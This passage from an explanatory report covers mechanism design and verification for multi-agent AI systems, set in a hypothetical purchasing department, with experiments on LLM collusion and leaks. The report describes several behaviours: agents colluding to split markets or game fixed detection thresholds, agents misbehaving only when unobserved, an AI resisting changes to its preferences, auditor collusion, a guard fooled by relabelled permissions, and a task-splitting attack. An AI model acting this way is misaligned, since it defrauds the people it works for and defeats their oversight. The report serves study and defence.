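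What an agent has seen affects what it expects from the other. An agent that saw a fault knows that the other saw none. An agent that saw nothing wrong puts the chance that the other also saw nothing wrong at two in three. The scores use this difference:

- An agent that reports "clean" earns 7/9 of a point if the other also reports "clean", and 1/9 if the other reports a fault.
- An agent that reports a fault earns 1 point if the other reports "clean", and loses 1 point if the other reports a fault too.

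An agent that saw nothing wrong expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying. An agent that saw a fault earns 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. The mechanism also deducts whatever an agent gains from an approval and prohibits any decision that doesn't match the reports. If both agents are honest, the company pays exactly the valid invoices without investigating any itself.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, this method can implement any behaviour the agents are able to carry out. Different types must hold different beliefs about the other agents, the designer must know those beliefs, and rewards must have no upper limit. The scores must be multiplied by at least *M*/δ, where *M* is the most that two types' payoffs from the same outcome can differ and δ is the smallest squared distance between their beliefs. If one type puts the chance of a "clean" report at 50%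 and another at 51%, δ is 0.0002 and the multiplier is 5,000 times *M*. Such large rewards may be harmless when they are only numbers in training, but an outside supplier would expect money.

The theorem also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and the approver example has a bad equilibrium too. If one agent always reports a fault and the other always reports "clean", neither gains by changing, and the company never pays anyone. If both agents agreed to always report "clean", each would earn 7/9 per invoice instead of an average of 2/3, and the company would pay every faulty invoice. Either agent could gain by breaking this agreement, so it would last only if they could enforce it. Bergemann and colleagues leave mechanisms that rule out such outcomes to future work.

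### Coupling two agents' rewards

Agents with opposite biases can correct each other. Suppose two buyer agents handle identical orders, and the company knows that one underspends by exactly as much as the other overspends, but doesn't know the size of the error. The average of what they spend is then the right amount. Penalising disagreement would bring their spending together, but they might agree on the wrong amount.

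The paper's solution makes each agent's reward depend on the difference between the two amounts. In the only equilibrium, this difference equals η × (*b*₂ − *b*₁), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the biases and η is a small number that the designer chooses. The difference therefore reveals both biases, and the rewards cancel them. If the biases are −€1,000 and +€1,000, each agent ends up €100 from the right amount when η is 0.1, and €10 from it when η is 0.01.

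The proof assumes that the biases lie on a known curve, along which one falls as the other rises. Two agents built on the same language model could easily violate this assumption by both overspending. If each overspends by €1,000, their amounts agree, so the rewards do not reduce the overspending. Bergemann and colleagues describe the case of biases that vary independently as an open problem.

### Letting a weaker agent set a stronger one's rewards

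A company may want to use a simple, trusted agent to supervise a capable, untrusted one. Suppose an older agent can tell how biased the buyer agent is by reading its written reasoning, but cannot work out what an order should cost. The older agent is also biased and would like every order to cost €1,000 too much. The company can let the older agent approve or reject the buyer's work, limit the buyer's spending, or choose the buyer's rewards. If the older agent rejects the buyer's work, the department spends a fixed €5,000.

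| What the older agent controls | Company's loss if the buyer is unbiased | Company's loss if the buyer overspends by €3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Spending limits | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Control over rewards lets the older agent replace the buyer's bias with its own. The company benefits from this only if the buyer is often biased. With these numbers, approval is best when the chance of a biased buyer is below about 9%, and rewards are best when it is above about 12%.

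The company can do better by offering the older agent a fixed menu of reward schedules. Each schedule exactly cancels one possible bias, so the older agent chooses a schedule by stating how biased the buyer is. Each schedule also rewards two extreme actions. If the older agent misstates the bias, these rewards lead the buyer to take an extreme action on some orders, which hurts the older agent more than the lie could help it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with this menu, the older agent will be honest and the buyer will always spend the right amount. The company doesn't need to know the older agent's bias, only a limit on how large it could be.

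In the purchasing department, that limit is €1,000, and the extreme actions could be spending €16,000 and spending minus €6,000. The payment tool would hold the €16,000 order for a human signature, and a negative order makes no sense. The mechanism needs these threats to deter the older agent from misstating the buyer's bias, so it conflicts with Bound 1.

### Whether AI agents have stable preferences

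All these results treat an agent as if it had stable preferences and pursued them. Bergemann and colleagues defend this in several ways. Training rewards some actions over others, so an agent's preferences could be whatever training has reinforced. More cautiously, if an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe them as if the agent were maximising something, without making any claim about what happens inside it. Economists describe people in the same way without understanding their brains. Market competition should also favour consistent agents, because others can exploit an agent whose choices are inconsistent.

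They add that incentives can shape the behavior of even an agent that understands nothing about its situation. For example, if developers retrain every agent they catch misbehaving, the remaining agents will tend to be those that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT models often passed standard consistency tests when dividing up budgets, and Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models made more consistent choices between pairs of outcomes. Both studies predate the strongest models of 2026. Consistent answers to short questions also don't establish that an agent will pursue the same goal through weeks of purchasing.

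Other evidence points to preferences that shift with context. sphelps's *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* describes an agent with an oil company's values that chose a car for a customer who wanted an electric one. It often picked a petrol car, but was more likely to respect the customer's wish when the customer would see its explanation. A stable desire to look helpful could also explain this. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree on whether, and to what extent, AI systems' goals are coherent.

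Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on it. This keeps the theory valid but makes it less useful in purchasing, because every invoice becomes part of the approver agent's prompt. A supplier that can change the agent's preferences with a well-written note can also change which rewards would keep it honest.

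Helen Qu of the Flatiron Institute questioned whether AI models will respond to incentives (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents*, 2026). Morris replied that the models are not rational and are "just algorithms at work", but that treating them as rational is worthwhile if it helps to predict and control what they do. That assumption therefore has to be tested for each agent. Kolt (2026) is more doubtful, arguing in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives might not work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret.

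UK AISI, the government institute whose Alignment Project supported the paper, points out that training can change an AI's preferences in response to its actions, which most economic models do not allow for. An AI that knows its preferences can be changed this way may act to avoid it.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies incentives during training. According to Newsroom America, models take turns as solvers and auditors, and the scheme penalises solvers caught cheating and auditors that miss it. The deployed agent then doesn't have to respond to incentives, because training has already shaped its behaviour. Elad Hazan of Princeton, a co-author, acknowledged that the agents could collude, but argued that rewarding auditors well enough and auditing the auditors can address this. Discussion of the accompanying post, *alignment as equilibrium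 design*, raised the problem of how to get good behaviour where nobody can check it.

The economics blog Knowledge Problem accepts the premise of stable preferences but criticises the fixed design, in which the designer starts with certain beliefs about the agent and never revises the rules. Its alternative is an electricity market where household devices bid every few minutes, so prices continually correct errors, and where an operator can change the rules. But those devices bid according to their owners' wishes, so the example doesn't show how to govern an agent whose goals are unknown.

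### If preferences are only roughly stable

Bergemann and colleagues prove nothing about agents that are only approximately consistent, but some consequences follow from their constructions.

Prohibitions are the most robust mechanism when an agent's goals and abilities are unknown. If the payment tool enforces a €7,100 limit, the buyer agent cannot exceed it, whatever its goals and however erratically it behaves. But €7,100 may not be the best limit, because the best limit depends on the agent's bias.

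Peer scoring can tolerate some error. A larger multiplier increases the loss from lying, so it can keep an agent honest even if the agent overlooks small gains. But it won't help if the agent overlooks larger gains as the stakes rise, or if its beliefs are wrong. In the approver example, an agent that saw nothing wrong should put the chance of a "clean" report from the other agent at 67%. If it puts that chance above 83%, it does better by reporting a fault it didn't see.

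Making coupled rewards more precise also makes them more fragile. When η is very small, each buyer's reward depends far more on matching the other agent than on spending its own preferred amount. Two agents that ignore small gains could therefore settle on the same wrong amount.

The menu of reward schedules works even if the supervisor is biased, but it can fail if the supervisor's estimates are inaccurate. If the older agent underestimates the buyer's bias by €500 in an honest mistake, the buyer will try to spend €16,000 on every order that should cost more than €9,500, which is 5% of all orders.

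Nobody has established a general limit on the damage that a small inconsistency in an agent's preferences can do. It might do the company little harm, as with a spending limit, or it might set off the action that a threat was meant to prevent. The outcome depends on the mechanism, so a company would have to work it out for each one.

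## Whether language-model agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes

Fines, deposits and auctions work only if agents recognize which actions leave them better off and choose those actions. Nobody can prove that a language model will do this, so a company that relies on such a mechanism has to test it on agents like those that will use it.

### How to test a mechanism

Suppose a purchasing department plans to fine suppliers that collude. It could first build a simulated market in which language models play the suppliers and the department sets their true costs.

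The first set of runs has no rule against collusion. Without this baseline, a low collusion rate under the fines might only mean that these agents rarely collude. The second set adds a written prohibition to the agents' prompts but no fines. The company has to explain any mechanism to the agents in words, and these runs measure how much the words alone reduce collusion. The third set adds the fines and changes nothing else.

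The company should run all three conditions with several language models, since fines may change one model's behavior but not another's. It should also run each model many times, because a model's behavior can vary between runs. It should decide what counts as collusion before the runs start, or it could later pick whichever measure happened to improve. If it adjusts the fines during early trials, it has to collect new runs for the final comparison.

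To find out whether agents respond to incentives, the company has to change the incentives and see whether the agents' behaviour changes. Bidding its true cost is rational for an agent in a second-price auction, but earns it no profit when the winner is paid its own bid. An agent that bids its true cost in both cases is probably following a habit.

### Honest bids in a second-price auction

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two of Meta's Llama models in 30 auctions each. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the agent with the highest value won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent always bid exactly 90. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

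The winner's inaccuracy did no harm, because its own bid doesn't affect what it pays. The losing bids set the price, but the published results cover only the winning bids. If the €90 supplier in the purchasing department overstated its cost by the same proportion as the highest winning bid, it would bid €100, and the company would pay €100, the same as if the suppliers had colluded. The experiment also didn't test a different payment rule, so it doesn't show whether Llama 4 Scout understood the incentive or simply repeated the number in its prompt.

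Albayaydh and Zhao also put a program between the agents to check each message before delivering it. The program rejects messages that, for example, break the order of turns or reveal a bid before the auction closes. They tested it on a bargaining task in which two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good more highly, so an even split achieved only 75% of the best total value.

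When the agents bargained freely and reached a deal, they achieved about 75% with the smaller model and 76% with the larger one. A fixed message format raised these figures to 76% and 84%, and adding the checks changed them to 78% and 83%. The checks barely changed the averages, but they made the smaller model more consistent, cutting its standard deviation from 15 percentage points to 8. The larger model's standard deviation fell from 7 to 6, which could be chance.

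Two models from one developer provide little evidence, and measurement errors nearly distorted the results. The scoring program counted three free negotiations as failures, but two had ended in agreement, in wording the program did not recognise. It also made Llama 4 Scout's bids look dishonest by reading the first number in each answer instead of the last. Companies that run such tests should read some transcripts before trusting a success rate.

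### How two firms can divide a market

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues compared a baseline, a written rule and a mechanism. Their market follows the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sell the same two products, and each firm can make one of them more cheaply.

The experiment repeats the set-up of *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which used costs of $40 and $50 per unit and this rule for each product:

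price = 100 − total output / 2

The competitive benchmark is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given the other's output. Each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to produce and about 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round.

The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes only the product it can make more cheaply, it sells 60 units at $70, with a profit of $30 per unit, and earns $1,800. In a single round, a firm could earn another $200 by also making 20 units of its rival's product. But the market continues for many rounds, and the rival might retaliate. In the 2024 experiment, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 settled into such a division without exchanging any messages.

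### The governance graph

The mechanism is a governance graph, which Pierucci and colleagues had proposed as a general way to govern groups of agents. It lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them.

| State | Consequence | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Not needed |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | The firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Sustained good behaviour, or credits that reduce the fine |
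| Suspended | The firm cannot produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A public file sets out the graph before the first round and cannot change during the run. Two programs apply the graph. The first, the Oracle, checks the evidence against fixed thresholds without using a language model. It tests for firms that change output in step or produce suspiciously similar quantities, for products that one firm dominates, and for firms that concentrate on one product.

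When the Oracle opens a case, the rules in the public file select a sanction. The second program, the Controller, checks that the graph permits the move, applies it and records the evidence and the result in an append-only log. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the public file, so an auditor can establish which rules applied and replay the decisions. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

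With the 2024 costs, a firm earning $1,800 is fined at least $630, while it gains $356 from dividing the market. Ignoring false accusations, the penalty condition implies that dividing the market becomes unprofitable once the firm expects a fine in more than about 56% of rounds. At the highest fine rate, a firm keeps no profit whatever it produces, so its only reason to change is the prospect of returning to good standing.

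### What the firms did

The experiment used three language models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gives six duopolies, or two-firm markets. Each duopoly completed 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90. Pierucci and colleagues adjusted the fines and other settings in earlier trials, then locked them and collected new runs.

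The outcome measure is a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how much firms specialise and how much one firm dominates each product (concentration), both relative to a competitive benchmark. Tier 0 means neither exceeds the benchmark. A run counts as severe, or tier 4, if specialisation is more than 2.5 times its competitive level, concentration is more than 1.8 times its competitive level, or both pass somewhat lower thresholds.

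| Outcome | No rule | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six duopolies, but the written prohibition had no reliable effect. The prohibition helped when Grok-4 Fast played itself, lowering the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40, but the mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself. The prohibition explicitly banned market division, but it also contained an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, as did the main prompt.

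The agents did not respond to the sanctions quite as the theory predicts. A rational firm that understood the rules and expected enforcement would have avoided collusion from the start, leaving little to punish. Instead, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Some of these may have been false alarms, but the agents appear to have adjusted only after they were sanctioned.

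The notices also advised firms to make both products, so repeated advice may explain part of the improvement. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

### What bound the results support

Severe collusion occurred in 5 of the 90 governed runs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 12%, so at best the data support an upper limit no tighter than about 12%.

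That reading treats the 90 runs as one random sample, but they come from six duopolies that the researchers chose. The published averages are consistent with all five severe runs coming from GPT-5 Mini playing itself. The rate for that pairing would then be 5 in 15, and the pooled figure would understate the risk for a company whose suppliers all used that model. Supporting a limit of 1% would require about 300 runs without a severe case for each combination of models the limit covers.

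Predictions about untested models have even weaker support. Each model appears in three of the six duopolies, so the duopolies are not independent. Even if they were an independent random sample of all possible duopolies, improvement in all six would show with 95% confidence only that the graph helps in at least 61% of possible duopolies.

The outcome measure also misses some collusion. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. Prices are then $70, as when the firms divide the market, and each firm earns $1,500, which is more than under competition. But neither firm specialises and neither product has a dominant seller, so the run would count as tier 0. The Oracle might detect the identical quantities, although firms could vary them slightly. Total profits fell by 16% under the governance graph, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

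No agent in the experiment had been trained to evade the rules, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. They also point out that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. The Oracle saw every quantity, and the researchers could calculate the competitive benchmark because they had set the costs themselves. The purchasing company sees only the bids, so it could not calculate the benchmark in the same way.

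### Mechanisms that exist only in the prompt

Sanctions are only one way to change how agents treat each other. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five mechanisms on 1,535 invented scenarios, each a game with two players and two choices. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each side does better by rejecting the limits, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both reject them than if both accept. This is a prisoner's dilemma, one of six classic games in the benchmark.

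A language model chooses for each side, and the score is the share of games that end with the highest total benefit. Without any mechanism, 15 models averaged 61%. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%, so the two models behaved in nearly opposite ways under the same incentives.

The wording of the prompts also affected the models' choices. When the prompts gave only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas and no story, the models made the self-interested choice 91% of the time on average. Bergemann and colleagues allow for this dependence on the prompt.

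Cobben and colleagues then tried the five mechanisms on six of the models, which scored 62% without them:

- **Messages:** the players can talk first, but nothing they say is binding.
- **Contracts:** a binding agreement fixes what they will do.
- **Payments:** money changes hands depending on their actions.
- **Penalties:** a player that breaks an agreement pays for it.
- **Mediator:** a trusted third party privately recommends an action to each player.

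The mediator raised the score by 31 percentage points, contracts raised it by only 3, and the other mechanisms fell in between. The gains also differed widely by model, averaging 4 points across the mechanisms for GPT-5 Mini and 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The researchers implemented all five mechanisms only as descriptions in the prompts. No mediator existed, no money moved, and each game lasted a single round, so an agent could not learn from a broken promise. The mediator mechanism may have succeeded largely because language models tend to follow recommendations from a trusted source.

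Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports a different ranking, based on CoopEval, a benchmark in which six language models made more than 50,000 decisions. On its scale, 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means full cooperation. Models scored 0.07 without a mechanism, 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.59 when they played repeatedly against the same partner. They scored 0.32 when given information about a partner's past behaviour, and 0.23 when that information included more detailed histories. The contracts transferred payoffs between players according to their actions, so they changed the incentives themselves.

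One theorem establishes that each of these mechanisms can support a cooperative equilibrium in the dilemmas tested, but the agents still have to find that equilibrium and play it. Scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 under the same guarantee.

### The case for prosocial agents

Contracts cannot enforce behaviour that nobody can verify. Suppose careful packing costs the winning supplier €4 per order and saves the purchasing company €10 in damage, but nobody can later establish how carefully the supplier packed. Payment then cannot depend on the packing, so a supplier that cares only about profit will not pack carefully, leaving the two firms together €6 worse off per order.

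In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) generalize this point. A contract must apply the same rule to all situations its terms cannot distinguish. If the best action differs between those situations, the rule will be wrong in at least one of them. They prove that some loss of total welfare then remains under every mechanism that meets their assumptions.

Most of the argument depends on one of those assumptions, that every available mechanism leaves some situations where no equilibrium among self-interested agents gives the best outcome. The loss follows almost immediately from this, so the dispute is over how often the assumption holds. The preprint makes the claim about "realistic" mechanisms, while the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* makes it about "common" ones.

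Their remedy is to build prosocial agents, which value other people's benefit alongside their own. Such an agent maximises

own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff

where λ measures how prosocial it is. Careful packing changes the supplier's payoff by −€4 and the total by +€6, so the supplier will pack carefully if λ is greater than 2/3.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on five language models by telling some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. In prisoner's dilemmas with a hidden choice of effort, selfish agents reached the best outcome only about 40% of the time, even when a program enforced their contract. They cooperated 82% of the time, as the contract required, but often put in less effort. Prosocial agents reached the best outcome almost every time, with or without a contract. Without hidden effort, and with a program enforcing the contract,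 the gap between the two groups fell from 60 points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

These results mainly show that agents told to maximise the group's payoff will do so. The written prohibition in the Cournot experiment failed, perhaps because it conflicted with an instruction to maximise profit, whereas this prompt replaced the selfish goal. With neither instruction, four of the five models behaved much like purely self-interested agents.

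Mechanism designers can reply that better evidence narrows the gap. A sensor that records shocks to the parcel might let the company pay for careful packing. Huang and colleagues accept that their theorem does not hold when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

The company also doesn't choose its suppliers' agents. Tewolde argues against assuming that every participant in an open market will receive the same moral instruction, or will keep following it under pressure to earn more. Huang and colleagues concede that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for prosociality. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes evaluating agents for such properties to inform their design and regulation. Truong, a co-author of the prosocial-agents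 paper, has also argued that aligned individuals are not enough without group-level design.

Prosociality of this kind would not even protect Bound 3. When the suppliers with costs of €80 and €90 collude, the cheapest supplier still fills the order and the extra €10 moves from the company to the suppliers, so the total payoff doesn't change. A supplier agent that values its own profit plus any multiple of the total payoff therefore still gains by colluding. It would refuse only if it also gave weight to the unfairness of the transfer or to keeping the rules.

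A loss of welfare does not by itself breach a risk bound. A payment tool that holds every large transfer for a signature will delay some urgent, valid payments, but the system still satisfies Bound 1.

### An average improvement and a guarantee

Suppose fines in the purchasing department worked as well as the governance graph and cut the share of orders with inflated prices from 50% to 5.6%. The company would overpay on about 560 orders a month instead of 5,000. That reduction could easily justify the fines, but Bound 3 allows no exceptions, so each of the remaining orders with inflated prices would still violate it.

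An average score can improve while the outcome that a risk bound is meant to limit becomes more common. In the game of Chicken, each driver hopes the other will swerve, and the worst outcome is a crash. Contracts slightly raised the average score in GT-HarmBench, but in Chicken, models told that the other side would swerve often drove straight. The crash rate rose from 6% to 38%, so adding contracts would have pushed it past a 10% limit.

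A guarantee needs a limit that holds however the agents respond. For the order with true costs of €80, €90 and €100, the company could announce before the auction that it will pay no more than €95. Honest bidding remains a dominant strategy because no bid affects this limit. If the two cheaper suppliers collude, they can overcharge by at most €5 instead of €10. The payment tool can enforce the limit whether or not the agents understand the auction. However, this limit is a weaker guarantee than Bound 3, and the order will go unfilled if every supplier's cost is above €95.

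## Combining guarantees about parts into a guarantee about the whole

The hypothetical purchasing department now has a payment tool that passed a model check, an approver agent with a measured miss rate, and an auction with a price limit. But management's bounds apply to the whole department, which can exceed them even when each part works as specified. Checking a single model of the whole department would avoid this problem, but the number of states in that model grows exponentially with the number of agents. Engineers therefore prove properties of each part and try to combine the results.

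### Contracts between the parts

The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract, which states what the part guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Engineers prove separately that each part meets its contract. They then discharge each assumption by showing that it follows from another part's guarantee or from a fact about the infrastructure.

A part here is an agent together with its tools, because nobody can prove what a language model will choose to do. For the version of Bound 1 that limits an order's total, the contracts might look like this:

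| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer agent and ordering tool | None about the other agents | Every order has a record of its full value, which never changes |
| Approver agent and clearing tool | The order record shows the full value | Clearances on an order never add up to more than its value, and an order above €10,000 gets none until a human has signed for that value |
| Payer agent and payment tool | Every clearance comes from the clearing tool | Payments on an order never add up to more than its clearances |

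The buyer's guarantee satisfies the approver's assumption. The payer's assumption depends on a fact about the infrastructure, for example that only the clearing tool holds the key for signing clearances. When both assumptions hold, if payments on an order total more than €10,000, its clearances do too, so the order's recorded value must also be above €10,000. The clearing tool therefore had a human signature for that value before it cleared anything on the order.

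Checking each part separately saves a lot of computation. If a system has three parts with 1,000 states each, separate checks cover 3,000 states in total, while a combined model could have a billion. A company can also replace one part and recheck only that part's contract.

### Assumptions that depend on each other

Contracts often depend on each other in both directions. Suppose the clearing tool checks the payment record to avoid clearing an invoice twice, and the payment tool updates that record from the clearances it receives. Each tool's contract then guarantees that the tool works correctly if the other one does. Together, the contracts don't prove that either tool works, because if both fail, neither contract's condition is met and so neither contract is violated.

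Engineers can avoid this circular reasoning by proving that each tool works correctly at every step, including the first, as long as the other has worked correctly at all earlier steps. If either tool ever failed, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both tools would have worked correctly until then, so the proofs guarantee that both work correctly at that step too. This contradiction shows that neither tool ever fails.

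The argument works for safety properties but not liveness properties. If the approver waits for the buyer to confirm a delivery, and the buyer waits for the approver to clear the invoice, both can wait forever. There is no first step at which "eventually" fails. One of them has to act without waiting for the other, for example when a deadline passes.

### An assumption that no part covers

The three contracts limit what the payment tool pays, but management wants to limit what leaves the company's bank account. Suppose the bank lets a regular supplier collect money by direct debit, and the supplier collects €12,000 for an order that nobody has signed for. The company has then broken Bound 1, even though every part has kept its contract.

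The missing assumption is that money leaves the account only through the payment tool. No component proof could cover this, because each describes one part and the direct debit involves none of them. Checking the assumption requires someone to read the company's agreement with its bank. More generally, every combined proof assumes that the parts affect one another and the outside world only through the channels in the system model.

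### Adding up failure rates

Contracts can also allow for failure. If each of the three parts breaks its contract on at most 1 order in 10,000, the department fails on at most 3 orders in 10,000, whether or not the failures are correlated.

To meet Bound 2 this way, each part would have to fail on at most 1 order in 30,000. Supporting that with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 failure-free orders for each part, compared with 30,000 for the whole department. When the guarantee is based on counting failures, measuring the whole therefore takes fewer orders than combining measurements of its parts.

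### Permissions that spread and permissions that go stale

Permissions should never grow when they are delegated, but this rule limits only what each agent may do, not how many agents may do it. Suppose the approver agent lets three helpers read an order's invoices, and each helper does the same for three more. After four rounds of delegation, 121 agents can read the invoices, including the approver. If one of them is a translation agent that also works for a supplier, the invoices have left the company even though no agent exceeded its permissions.

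Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that permission is a property of the whole workflow and can fail without an attacker. The evidence is three faults in one production platform. In the first, a gateway that was supposed to confine each user's session to a workspace silently gave the session wider access when it failed to do so. In the second, the platform reported that it had confined a session when it had not, so later steps relied on a limit that didn't exist. In the third, the platform checked the identity of add-on agents but not whether they were running approved software.

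Engineers fixed the first two faults by making the request fail whenever the platform could not set the limit. Tallam, who works for the vendor Kamiwaza AI, accepts that three cases from one system do not prove the general theory. The cases show how ordinary error handling can violate an assumption that another component relies on.

A permission can also become invalid during a task. Suppose the payer agent holds a ten-minute permission and can make 30 payments a minute. If the finance team withdraws the permission just after issuing it, but the payment tool checks only the expiry time, up to 300 payments can still go out, or more if the agent is faster. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin that limits the number of uses instead. If the tool has to check for a withdrawal after every five payments, at most five can go out after a withdrawal, whatever the agent's speed.

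### Disclosures that combine

Two disclosures can each be harmless and still reveal a secret together. Suppose no supplier may learn another's bid, and the winner is paid the second-lowest bid. The buyer agent announces which three firms it has invited, and the payer agent publishes the winner's name and its payment of €90. The announcement contains no prices, and the payment record shows that someone bid €90 but not who. If all three firms bid, a losing firm that did not bid €90 can combine the two disclosures to infer that the other losing firm did.

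The supplier that bid €100 knows that it did not bid €90 and can see from the payment record which firm won, so it can infer that the remaining firm bid €90. If it wants to form a coalition, it now knows whose bid sets the price.

Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general, partly because nobody can specify exactly what a language model will infer from its sources. The paper cites an attack that divides a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together violate security policy. The attack reportedly succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. A company can prohibit combinations it knows to be dangerous and record which sources went into each result, but neither measure covers a combination that nobody has thought of.

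### Rules lost in a handover

Suppose management tells the buyer agent never to split a purchase to avoid needing a signature. The buyer passes the task to a helper with the summary "get the office chairs by Friday". The helper, which has never seen the rule, places two orders of €9,000 each. Each order has its own record, so the three contracts hold.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term "constraint drift" for cases where a rule is still in the original instructions but no longer governs the action that matters. A summary can omit the rule, the rule can become separated from a delegated permission, or training that rewards only finished tasks can weaken its effect.

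To measure one form of drift, they replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a dataset of multi-agent systems that handle private information in healthcare, finance, law and business. They compared a filter on the final answer with one that also checked messages and shared memory. The table gives the share of runs that leaked forbidden information in each place:

| What the filter checks | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
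|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| The final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| All three | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

An auditor who read only the final answers would see leaks fall by almost nine tenths, but the share of runs with a leak anywhere barely changed, from 68.9% to 68.8%. Checking all three places reduced that share to 5.7%. This was a replay, so the agents could not react to the filter. The experiment also did not test whether rules still hold after delegation.

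Li and colleagues propose storing each important rule as a signed record with a version number. A program outside the agents would check the current record before every critical action, so the rule would hold even if no agent passed it on. They prove that every critical action then complies with the rules in force, assuming that no critical action can bypass the check and that the program correctly identifies what each action will do. The second assumption is realistic for a bank transfer but much less so for a command that can run any software.

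A check can also fail because it uses the wrong record. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with a planning agent that held a restricted file. The agent could give the work to an internal specialist or to a more rewarding external one, but using the external specialist required approval. In some scenarios, an ordinary step such as relabelling the file changed its visible permission to "allowed", although the original restriction still applied.

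A guard that checked the file's visible permission label let the file leave improperly in 22 of 96 runs. A second guard, which checked the original restriction and any approvals since, let nothing through in the same 96 scenarios. The first guard worked as designed, but its design relied on the false assumption that only an approval could change the label. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 failures, and two of the four language models had none.

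Agents given a detailed written rule also committed no violations in 384 runs, and they attempted none. With the better guard, agents attempted prohibited actions in 51 of 384 runs. The guard blocked all of them, and the agents then finished 44 of those tasks safely. The written rule's result supports only an upper limit of about 1% on the violation rate, and only for these models and tasks. The guard's result follows from its design and holds for any model, as long as the guard's record is correct. The scenarios were artificial, and only the planning agent made decisions, so this part of the study did not test how several agents interact.

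### Agents that join or leave

A proof about particular agents may not apply once the set of agents changes. Suppose the company lets each of its two payer agents pay up to €5,000 per order without a signature, which keeps their combined unsigned payments within €10,000. In a busy month, it adds a third payer with the same software and limit. Each payer still keeps to its limit, but together they can now pay €15,000.

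The company can avoid this by dividing a fixed €10,000 among however many payers there are. The proof then holds for any number of payers, because adding one does not increase the total. Not every design has such a simple argument, and no algorithm can decide for every design whether it is safe at all group sizes.

Removing an agent also requires care, because it may have passed permissions to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA that can withdraw a single link in a network of delegations, and explains that a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path still authorises it. If the buyer and the approver both use the same helper, a proof that assumes removing the buyer also removes the helper's access would therefore be wrong.

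New agents may also change how existing ones behave. In May 2026, the startup Emergence AI published *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a study of five simulated worlds, each with ten agents and planned to run for 15 days. Four worlds each used a single language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed models. The study lists the conditions that were the same in all five, including the agents' roles and explicit bans on theft, violence, arson and deception.

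Verdict reports that the Claude agents committed no violence among themselves, but that Claude agents in the mixed world committed theft and intimidation. Fortune (2026) reports 683 crimes in the Gemini world and two in the GPT-5-mini world, which lasted only seven days.

This is weak evidence that mixing caused the change. Each condition had only one world, and the ten agents in a world influence one another, so they don't count as independent observations. A second mixed world might have been peaceful. Emergence also sells agent systems, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue for combining language models with formal verification, so the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

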